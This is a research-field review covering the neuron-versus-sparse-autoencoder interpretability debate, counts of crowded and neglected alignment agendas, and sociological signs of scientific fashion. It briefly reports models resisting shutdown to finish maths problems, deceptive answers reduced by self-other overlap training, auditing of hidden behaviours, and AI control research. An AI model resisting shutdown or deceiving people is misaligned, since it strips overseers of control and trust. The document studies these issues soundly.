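The argument reached a much larger audience on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He wrote that the evidence for superposition, some of it his own, "was misread". A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the essay treats each direction, or "pole", separately. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

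Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata thinks neurons in language models pick up related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

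The essay's most useful evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had seemed interpretable. In a version with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had many more of these mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against superposition in that image model, though language models have far more concepts to represent.

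The 90 percent figure is less informative because both the model and the method had changed since the 1.7 percent result in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the earlier project, and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on this choice.

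In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list seems random until one notices that Italy produces everything on it. The example is meant to show how a hidden theme can be missed, but it also shows how a clever person can find a theme in almost any list. An explanation deserves more trust if it predicts cases that its author hasn't seen.

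*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical paper, tried to provide such predictions. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description can pass without distinguishing a concept from closely related ones. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strongest activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some were "genuinely polysemantic". Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on the essay.

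In November, support came from a fellowship programme at another company, Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only at what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result agrees with Cammarata's general picture but is based on a different measurement. One neuron fires on two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" to the output for both. Part of the old disagreement about neurons may therefore have come from studying either their inputs or their outputs but not both.

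Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, was less impressed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that he found its definition of a single meaning too loose. In Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The objection matters for safety because researchers would have to understand combinations of neurons, as well as individual neurons, to rule out a dangerous plan.

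Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the neurons they studied raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9 percent. They tested one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the test on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the increase in loss within the same limit, but more neurons in total.

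| Model family | Growth in model size | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own model also looked less sparse when more of its neurons were counted. It sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one group that is always active. Tigges and colleagues had not applied their rule to the always-active group. When that group was included, the rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. These results don't show that the neurons have more than one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 percent figure. But even someone who could read every neuron perfectly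 would have 286,000 to read for each token of the largest Gemma 3 model, so AI would have to do most of the reading.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, SAEs could still be needed elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer to the next. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so information there must be compressed more, but superposition everywhere in the model would create too much interference. Many SAEs, including part of Gemma Scope, were trained on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, the premise was roughly correct for the residual stream but wrong for MLP neurons.

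Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same weakness that first counted against SAEs. A safety team that wants to catch harmful prompts should therefore probably still start with a classifier. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons now compete with SAEs for finding things a team doesn't already know to look for, without the extra training SAEs require.

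### Was the convergence a mistake?

The case against the crowd is that it inherited a weak baseline and seldom checked it. Marks and colleagues' code had been public since March 2024, about twenty months before the first version of the Transluce work appeared in November 2025. During that time, anyone who used the benchmark could have measured the neurons before the projection and found most of the hundredfold difference, even with the old way of estimating importance. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers had worked with these measurements before, but recent circuit papers left them out. The original evidence was also weaker than its reputation suggested. Cammarata says that the 2020 paper that introduced superposition showed one example circuit, that he never saw another, and that he knows of no second one published since.

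Most people building SAEs were relying on the same few results, so their number added little evidence that neurons were the wrong units to study, much as in an information cascade. A newcomer in 2024 could still reasonably have assumed that somebody had ruled neurons out, because so many capable people were building SAEs. Researchers also had little incentive to test this premise, since whoever did so would have done all the work while others got most of the benefit, and a new SAE design was a safer way to get a paper.

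Much of what the crowd built was still useful after researchers changed their minds about SAEs. Arora and colleagues took their test sentences and much of their code from Marks and colleagues, and compared neurons with SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. Without these, they would have had to design a task, persuade SAE researchers that it was fair, and train dozens of SAEs for comparison. That would have taken far more work, and supporters of SAEs could have blamed the result on bad training. Because the team instead beat the standard SAEs on an established test, its result was hard to dismiss. The random-network and DeepMind tests also relied on methods and SAEs that the crowd had developed. Critics could find the faults of SAEs quickly because everyone was using roughly the same methods.

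The crowd deserves only part of the credit for the correction. Shared tools made the premise easy to check, but they had been available for well over a year before anyone checked it, and the people who did had already come to doubt SAEs. Some of the tools also discouraged the check, since a ready-made library of SAE features gave people a reason to study features. In 2024, it would have been sensible to keep most of the shared infrastructure and have a few people work on neurons, probes and random networks from the start. This would have taken only a small part of the effort, because none of those tests needed a large team.

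It is hard to say how much the mistake slowed research. In 2023 it was reasonable to bet that neurons were as hard to interpret as people believed, and if they had been, concentrating on sparse autoencoders would now look far-sighted. An early return to neurons might also have achieved less than it does now, because modern models may be easier to interpret than the ones researchers had then, and AI agents that can examine thousands of neurons are recent.

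Researchers have at least been able to move away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind moved people to other work within two years of the first results, though it released a second Gemma Scope in December 2025. Goodfire once promoted SAEs and now argues that they aren't needed. Anthropic has people on both sides. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new kind of SAE that averages a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation, and in November its fellows published the work on neurons. The greater danger may now be a rush away from SAEs. IBTimes UK reports that an OpenAI employee described Cammarata's essay as historic before the technical paper was out, and the labelling study that would test the essay's best-known number hasn't been published yet.

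## Which alignment agendas are crowded, and is the neglect of the others a mistake?

The most crowded agendas in 2025, by number of papers and posts, were red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures), interpretability and tests of what models can do. The *Shallow review* sorts one year's work, up to the end of November 2025, into 74 categories and lists the outputs in each. The five largest categories have 190 outputs in total, more than the 37 smallest combined. The table shows some of the largest and smallest categories, with the review's rough estimates of full-time staff.

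| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | over 100 |
| Sparse coding (mostly sparse autoencoders) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models' behaviour in training) | 18 | over 500 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Debate | 6 | no estimate |
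| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |
| Tiling agents (how a system could modify itself and keep its goals) | 4 | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |

Nobody has a reliable headcount for the whole field. The estimate of about 600 full-time technical researchers is from September 2025 and covers people at known safety organisations. At the review's growth rate of around 20 percent a year, that number would be roughly 750 by the end of 2026. But the low ends of the review's own staff estimates add up to about 1,640, partly because it counts many more people at the large companies and partly because one person can appear under several agendas.

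Many people who write safety papers also work outside the organisations that such headcounts cover. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3 percent (999 papers) at the two that had announced their papers by mid-2026. Among those that could be checked, only about one in six had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the line between safety papers and others is rough, but the field is evidently growing fastest among people these headcounts miss.

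### How many agendas does the field really have?

A field with 74 agendas is not very diverse if nearly everyone works on three of them. Economists and ecologists deal with this by calculating an effective number. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the agendas' shares of the total, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Two agendas with equal shares of the work give an effective number of 2. If one has 90 percent of the work, the number falls to 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

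The review lists 772 outputs across the 74 categories, excluding its lists for companies. The effective number is 42, which suggests a diverse field. Sparse coding, the second-largest category, has less than 6 percent of the total. But the result depends heavily on which categories count as separate.

| How the outputs are grouped | Groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| As the review lists them | 74 | 42 |
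| Sparse coding and reverse engineering merged | 73 | 35 |
| All interpretability merged | 61 | 12 |
| All interpretability merged, and all tests and red-teaming merged | 50 | 8 |
| The review's seven broad headings | 7 | 4.5 |
| Nearly everything that studies or uses today's kind of model merged | 4 | 1.5 |

The right grouping depends on the question. The fine categories are better for checking whether teams are duplicating each other's experiments, because a person studying lie detectors seldom repeats the work of a person studying training data. Someone worried about correlated failure would learn more from the coarse ones. The last row merges black-box work, interpretability, tests and the use of AI to supervise AI, and keeps only theory, multi-agent work and "safety by construction" separate. This division is crude, since some of the merged work is theoretical and some multi-agent work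 uses current models. But if lessons from today's models turned out not to carry over to much stronger ones, most of the field's 74 agendas would be at risk of failing together.

Counting staff instead of papers lowers the effective number to about 9, using the low end of each of the review's 64 staff estimates. Most of the drop comes from iterative alignment, which has 500 or more people. Without them, the effective number is 22. Iterative alignment has only 18 listed outputs, whereas tiling agents has 4 from at most ten people. Company teams put much of their effort into products and write up that work in long reports that count as one output or not at all.

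Counting papers also understates how neglected theory is compared with interpretability. Interpretability has about three times as many outputs as theory but at least five times as many staff, even with the lowest estimates for interpretability and the highest for the eight theoretical agendas that have estimates.

### What the counts leave out

Each entry in the review took only about two hours to compile. *Methodology* says that the review tries to include work that is early or hard to explain, "but in general we fail", and that it mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about. Conference papers have a different bias, because researchers in AI control publish mostly elsewhere. AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The review lists 22 outputs on it for a single year, but the three conferences accepted only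 9 papers on it from 2019 to mid-2026. Interpretability has a similar share in both sources, with 26 percent of the review's outputs and 28 percent of the conferences' safety papers.

Some outputs also appear under more than one agenda. OpenAI's paper on persona features, for example, is listed under emergent misalignment, character training and model diffing (the study of how fine-tuning changes a model). This makes the field look larger and its agendas more separate than they are.

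The review's first version also contained invented titles. A commenter from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, pointed out that all three outputs listed for its agenda had made-up titles, although the links led to real work. A listed critique of the agenda did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The compilers had used language models to collect and sort links, and they have since replaced the titles. The count stayed at three, and even dozens of similar errors would hardly change the effective number. The error is a better reason to distrust the details of small entries, which few readers know well enough to correct, than to distrust the count.

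### Do researchers choose problems because they are easy?

A count can show that an agenda is small, but not that it should be larger. John Wentworth makes the best-known argument that the field neglects what matters. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. The other works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and keeps getting funded.

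A field can become very lopsided in this way without anyone following anyone else. Suppose 100 people start on a hard agenda and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of those remaining leave the hard agenda while a tenth leave the easy one. After three years, about 12 people are left on the hard agenda and 73 on the easy one. The easy agenda then has 85 percent of the researchers, though newcomers had no preference for it. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might still be the right ones to work on. His selection model explains the field's current shape whether or not they are, so it can't show that the field has gone wrong.

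He adds two causes. Newcomers who are put off by a hard problem because they see no way to start on it will find a reason to prefer something easier. Company leaders who want to build advanced AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever expert's view of alignment lets them continue. His remedy is to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the present one. Zollman's models give some support to having a separate community, but only for very hard questions.

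Wentworth says he assumes his essay's central claim, that most of the field is searching in the wrong place. Critics challenged that claim. One reviewer wrote that much of what the essay attacks is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that it misdescribed recruits' technical backgrounds. A researcher who can make progress on a moderately important problem may well contribute more than one who makes none on the most important problem.

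Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, objected that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on it. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that ignored the true nature of language. Most neural network papers were useless for building general AI, but the approach worked. Gao added that the important papers were not the popular ones at the time. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the first major paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed.

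Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work wins attention, not about the amount of bad work. Gao's examples partly support him, because they show a field giving its attention to the wrong papers, but they also show that the field can recover if a few well-funded groups ignore the fashion. The analogy with alignment is imperfect, though, because a larger language model was visibly better than a smaller one, so people who had backed the right approach could prove it within a year or two.

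In the same exchange, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He said it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He dismissed most of the work on deliberately misaligned models and on scalable oversight, which includes debate. So he partly approves of the agenda that many people call crowded, and his example of the easy option is debate, which had six outputs in a year. Dung and Mai, by contrast, wanted much more work on debate. Critics who agree that the field is badly distributed can still disagree about who should move where, so a funder can't satisfy them all by supporting small agendas.

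### Why a small agenda may deserve to be small

Some agendas may be neglected because people tried them and got stuck. The *Shallow review* lists *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* among the year's five outputs on heuristic explanations, a programme to predict rare model behaviour by mathematical argument. Max Harms, who proposed CAST, a plan to train AI systems to care only about remaining correctable, later published *Serious Flaws in CAST*. This self-criticism is healthy, but it is also a reason a newcomer might sensibly choose a different agenda.

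Theorists also lack feedback. A team that builds a lie detector can find out within a month whether it catches lies in a new model. A theorist of agency can find out whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem will matter for any system that someone builds. An extra theorist could contribute a lot or almost nothing, and neither the theorist nor a funder may be able to tell for years. That is a poor reason to abandon theory, because the lack of feedback hides successes as well as failures, but it makes funding more theory riskier than you would expect from how few people work on it.

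The field once leaned towards theory. For most of the 2000s and early 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of very few organisations working on alignment, and its research was mainly mathematical and philosophical. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* who had received MIRI's support credited it with important progress in agent foundations, but described an echo chamber that engaged too little with earlier research. By 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was sceptical of Paul Christiano's proof-based programme because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", and called interpretability probably the field's most widely respected direction.

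Seen over twenty years, the small size of theory today is partly a correction, but a correction can go too far. The eight theoretical agendas with staff estimates have between 14 and 73 people, and some of them depend on one or two. If those people left, the field would lose the knowledge of what they had tried, which is much harder to rebuild than to maintain. This is a reason to keep a few people on each promising theory, but not to move hundreds of people into theory.

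### Nanda's case that interpretability is too popular

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside a model, was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. His complaint carries more weight because he helped build the field, which had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years.

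Wiblin summarises three reasons that Nanda gave. The subject is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning that clever people find the idea of understanding alien minds irresistible. Its tutorials and guides, several of which Nanda wrote, are better than those in newer areas. Beginners also need less computing power than they would for most machine-learning research.

These are all reasons why people enter, but none is evidence that the work makes AI safer. A student who chooses interpretability because it has a good tutorial will indeed be productive sooner, but only because earlier researchers happened to write tutorials for this subject rather than another. If people choose a subject because it is easy to start, a funder could redirect some of them fairly cheaply by paying for equally good courses and starter projects on, say, control or debate.

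In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Nanda describes moving from a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a medium one, and warns against massively scaling down investment in it. He also thought that AI safety as a whole had far too few people. The *Shallow review* supports this view, estimating that safety staff make up less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of five leading AI companies. An agenda can be too large compared with other safety agendas and still receive less than society should spend on it. Someone who would otherwise build ordinary AI products should be welcome in interpretability, but someone equally able to do control research should perhaps choose that instead.

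### The argument over a "pragmatic vision"

DeepMind's interpretability team acted on a similar judgement. In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. They then choose a measurable task that stands in for the problem and try the simplest method first. The team had already lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after a simpler method beat them.

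Nanda gives an example in Wiblin's interview. Another organisation had found that models sometimes resisted being shut down, which looked like a wish to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of the team, read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish a set of mathematics problems. When he told them that being shut down mattered more than finishing, they stopped resisting. The team had planned to use more elaborate tools, but ended the project there.

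Gao defended the ambitious version. His group at OpenAI had trained small models in which most connections were zero, and had traced simple behaviours to circuits a person could follow. He argued that people who understand why a system works can anticipate failures they haven't seen, whereas a method tuned to today's tasks may stop working without warning.

Both sides can draw on the history of sparse autoencoders. Pragmatists can argue that a practical test in 2023 would have revealed their weaknesses two years earlier. Supporters of ambitious work can argue that researchers learned a lot about models from them that no single practical test would have measured. Wentworth's streetlight metaphor applies to stand-in tasks too, because they are chosen to be measurable. Whether progress on such a task helps with the eventual problem depends on how closely the two resemble each other. Detecting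 harmful requests is close to the problem of preventing misuse today, but much less like finding out whether a very capable model is hiding a plan.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Ambitious work needs only some teams to continue it, and the review estimated that 100 to 200 people were still working on reverse engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The risk is that everyone copies DeepMind's change of direction. A team with its own models and a product to protect has good reasons to work on immediate problems, but an academic group with a five-year grant may not share those reasons.

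### Could work on well-understood problems do harm?

Wei Dai makes a stronger claim than Wentworth or Nanda. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one with illegible problems. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, so Dai thinks such work has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk.

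Suppose a legible problem needs 60 researcher-years and an illegible one needs 40, and leaders will release the AI as soon as the legible one is solved. With ten people on the legible problem and five on the other, the release comes after six years, with only 30 researcher-years spent on the illegible problem. Adding five people to the legible problem would bring the release forward to year four, with the illegible problem only half done. Adding them to the illegible problem instead would get it solved before the release. Convincing leaders that the illegible problem is real could also work, because they would then wait for both.

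All of this depends on leaders waiting to release the AI. If they released it after five years even with problems unsolved, neither problem would be finished at the present rate. Adding five people to the legible problem would finish it in time and make nobody worse off. One of Dai's commenters thought this early release was closer to the truth, and expected competition to push companies to release a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The *Shallow review* reports that the leaders of one major company put the chance of an AI disaster at 25 percent, and they are still building more capable systems. That counts against Dai's assumption, though continuing to build a technology is different from releasing a system with a known fault.

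Another commenter objected that legibility comes in degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it. Emergent misalignment may be an example, since people took the danger of narrow fine-tuning more seriously after seeing what it did to GPT-4o. A reader who largely agreed with Dai still wasn't very worried that progress on legible problems would give leaders false confidence and use up time.

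Another limit of the concentration figures is that they cover only the agendas the review includes. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, the concentration of power in an economy run by AI, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Most of these barely appear among the review's 74 categories. If Dai is right about what matters, the figures leave out the most neglected agendas, and an even spread over the included ones would not help.

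His argument is a persuasive reason to spend some effort explaining obscure problems, which takes little work and is useful whether or not leaders would wait. It is a much weaker reason to stop working on legible problems. Stopping would be a serious mistake if leaders would not wait, and the available evidence doesn't favour the assumption that they would.

### What funders do about it

Funders can change the distribution more directly than essays can. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, probably has the largest effect. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conferences' 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. The *Shallow review* names Coefficient Giving as a supporter of at least 26 agendas, from sparse coding to the three-person learning-theoretic agenda. This breadth is reassuring, but it also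 means that a small grant-making team's judgement affects a large part of the field outside the companies.

In 2025 it invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, an average of just under $2 million each. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $40 million would pay for 200 researcher-years, enough to staff all eight of the theoretical agendas that have staff estimates, at the high end of those estimates, for more than two and a half years. This much money could easily double the smallest agendas. It will probably be harder to find people able to do the work and to decide which agendas deserve them. A published list of areas may also lead applicants to describe their existing work in the funder's terms, so the titles of the winning proposals may suggest more variety than the research has.

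The UK AI Security Institute has gone further in deliberately choosing areas with few researchers. Its alignment team works on debate and on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety process would succeed given enough data and computing power. Its staff wrote or co-wrote at least three of the six debate outputs in the review, so without the institute, debate would look nearly abandoned.

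The institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It sought applicants from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning, which resembles Wentworth's advice to recruit people with different training. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Those teams have had less than a year, so their publications are little evidence yet of whether the choices were good. A better early sign would be whether the mathematicians and economists among them are still working on alignment when their grants end.

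AE Studio uses its own money to search for neglected ideas without committing to any agenda. Its team of about 15 people works with theorists who lack engineers, builds quick prototypes, and looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. Its best-known method is self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. In a simple test scenario, it reduced deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 percent in a small model and from 100 to under 10 percent in two larger ones.

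Looking for a negative tax is a sensible way to find methods that companies will adopt, but those methods are also the least likely to stay neglected, because companies already have reasons to develop anything that improves their products. The criterion would also reject Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be too expensive for private firms, and most of agent foundations, which offers no product. AE Studio's three listed outputs are on deception, the mathematics of how models predict text, and models' reports of subjective experience. Such a broad search can find a promising idea, but other groups would then have to pursue it before anyone could learn whether it works beyond the first demonstration.

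## How can coordination be told from fashion while it is happening?

Funders have to decide whether to add people to a crowded agenda long before anyone knows how the research will turn out. Sociologists have tried to identify fashions in science since at least the 1960s, mostly in hindsight, but their work suggests what to look for while a crowd is still forming.

### What scholars have looked for

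The sociologist Diana Crane asked in a 1969 paper whether fashion exists in science at all. One way to investigate is to compare when people join a subject with when its new ideas appear. Another study Crane published that year, under the name Crane-Hervé, allows this comparison. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) examined 25 years of publications on one research problem in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 percent of the authors had published on the problem.

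Suppose the subject had 100 authors and 30 innovations. The first five authors would have produced ten innovations, or two each. The other 20 would have appeared while 95 more people joined, or about one for every five newcomers. This lower rate doesn't necessarily count against the newcomers, because the easiest ideas had probably gone by then and many newcomers may have been testing ideas instead of proposing them. The timing of innovations shows roughly how many new ideas a larger crowd brings, but not why people joined it.

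Other scholars have looked at how quickly a subject rises and falls. In *Intellectual Fads in Political Science*, Peng (1994) counted articles on two subjects that had gone out of favour. Articles on one of them, political socialization (the study of how children acquire political attitudes), peaked in 1974 and fell to a low point in 1983. Small recoveries in 1989 and 1991 disappeared when Peng left out authors who had published on the subject only once.

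This method works only in retrospect. In 1975, a year after the peak, one observer remarked that few fields of political science had expanded as much. A sharp fall also doesn't prove that a subject was a fad, since researchers may leave because they have answered their question. But Peng's history includes a clue that people could have used at the time. From 1971, critics pointed out that there was little evidence linking children's political attitudes to their behaviour as adults, though that link was a large part of the reason for studying those attitudes. The number of articles kept rising for another three years. Some were probably under way before the criticism appeared, but a funder in 1972 could have asked whether new projects were addressing it.

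Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied a bandwagon while it was still growing. She interviewed cancer researchers, administrators and company managers, and observed laboratories, until 1986. She defines a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach. Like the neutral definition of herding, this leaves open whether they are right to do so.

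The oncogene theory holds that certain normal genes can change and cause cancer. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. The agency created the oncogene category only in 1983, so some of this growth may have come from relabelling existing research.

Fujimura's explanation is that researchers could adopt the theory and a set of standard tools as a package. They could use the theory to decide which genes to study and to interpret the results, and they could do the experiments with recombinant DNA methods, which let biologists copy genes and move them between organisms. These methods took great skill at first, but by the mid-1980s researchers had step-by-step manuals, materials they could order by post, and machines that did work once worthy of a doctoral thesis. Oncogene researchers received so many requests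 for their probes, the pieces of DNA used to find a gene, that one group had a technician working on them full-time. The group eventually handed its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, the centre that Furman and Stern studied.

Scientists took up oncogene research for different reasons. One senior scientist, who had long studied how radiation makes cells cancerous, sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the new methods so they could test whether radiation altered oncogenes. A graduate student in immunology switched to the field after a professor pointed out that there was funding. The student reasoned that a later change was always possible. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining "primarily because it was a bandwagon".

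The bandwagon Fujimura studied in cancer research was not necessarily a fashion in the sense used here. It grew partly because training, materials and trained colleagues made the work more productive, and partly because jobs and grants made it more attractive without making it more productive. Fujimura set out to explain how the bandwagon formed and did not try to establish whether cancer research benefited from it.

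Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the standard tool in a similar package, with superposition as the theory. Fujimura leaves open whether such packages drive other bandwagons, but this one probably helped draw researchers to SAEs. A package makes a subject easy to enter whether or not its theory is true, so a rush of newcomers after the tools appear is only weak evidence of coordination or fashion.

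### Seven questions to ask about a crowd

The models and histories in earlier sections suggest several observable differences between coordination and fashion.

| Question | Signs of coordination | Signs of fashion | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people arrive by independent reasoning? | They looked at different evidence and reached the same conclusion | They all rely on the same few papers or people | Ask recent arrivals what convinced them and what they checked themselves |
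| Do others make a newcomer's project worth more? | Newcomers use other teams' work and produce things those teams use | Newcomers can name only jobs, funding or excitement | Ask what would become harder if half the others left, then trace who uses whose code and data |
| Did anyone test the founding results early? | Other teams repeat them and compare them with simple methods | New papers build on them without checking | Look for independent replications, and for the simplest method that might do the same job |
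| Do people who reject the premise use the tools? | Sceptics and people on other agendas use them | Only believers use them | Look at who uses the tools and for what |
| Does effort fall after negative results? | People drop the uses that failed and keep the ones that work | People carry on as before, or all leave at once | Compare the projects that start before and after the result |
| Does the latest entrant still add much? | Recent projects answer questions that earlier ones left open | Recent projects repeat earlier ones with small changes | Read the last ten outputs and ask what the field would lose without each |
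| Does a serious rival still have staff? | Some team could still show that the main agenda is wrong | The rivals survive only in old papers | Count the people and computing power behind the best rival |

It is easy to overestimate how independently researchers chose an agenda. If 14 of 20 recent arrivals say the same paper convinced them, and the other six each name something different, the effective number of reasons is 1/(0.7² + 6 × 0.05²), or about 2, using the same formula as for the effective number of agendas. An onlooker who thinks twenty capable people are unlikely to be wrong should therefore count them as about two, unless many of the 14 tested the paper's claims before they joined.

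It also helps to find out what changed just before the crowd formed. Barber's *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science* traces fashion in social science to sources that include new ideas, methods, recruits, funds and professorships. If a new method came first and the money followed, people may have been responding to what the method could do. They were more likely to be responding to the money if it came before any result. In oncogene research the methods came first, but the immunology student arrived after the money, so the answer can differ between early and late joiners.

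Czarniawska and Panozzo (2008), in *Trends and Fashions in Management Studies*, draw on the nineteenth-century sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who thought that people imitate ideas both for their quality and for the standing of whoever proposed them. They argue that nobody can separate the two at the time, because prestige looks like quality. That is probably true for someone who only watches or interviews researchers, but an experiment can partly separate them. A funder could give outside reviewers two versions of a result, one naming a famous laboratory and one naming nobody, and compare the ratings. If the famous name makes a large difference, prestige accounts for part of the result's appeal.

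Asking whether others make a project worth more also needs care. Nearly every newcomer to a popular agenda uses its tools, but that may only show that the tools make it easier to publish. A senior researcher told Fujimura that young scientists need data quickly to win their first grant, so they avoid the fundamental problems, take "one little piece" of the bandwagon and add it to a "well-plowed field". Such a person benefits from the crowd without giving it much, so it is important to check whether anyone uses what the newcomer produces.

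Methods that interest only believers in a theory are less useful if the theory turns out to be wrong. In 1984 the US National Cancer Institute spent $198 million on molecular genetics. Its director told Fujimura that some of this went to people who kept coming across oncogenes while "looking for something else". Their use of the same methods was good evidence that the methods would be useful even if the oncogene theory failed.

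Publications may offer a rough way to measure whether researchers are coordinating or following fashion. *Whats next?* (2023) used 125 scientific topics to train models that predict popularity six years ahead. It describes earlier research in which topics mentioned in papers' methods sections tended to grow, while those mentioned in results sections tended to decline. A plausible reason is that a topic moves into the methods section when people use it to study something else. *Whats next?* itself found that topics with many review articles relative to original research tended to lose popularity. Neither pattern shows that a topic deserves its popularity, and choosing topics that are active today probably biased the sample towards successful ones.

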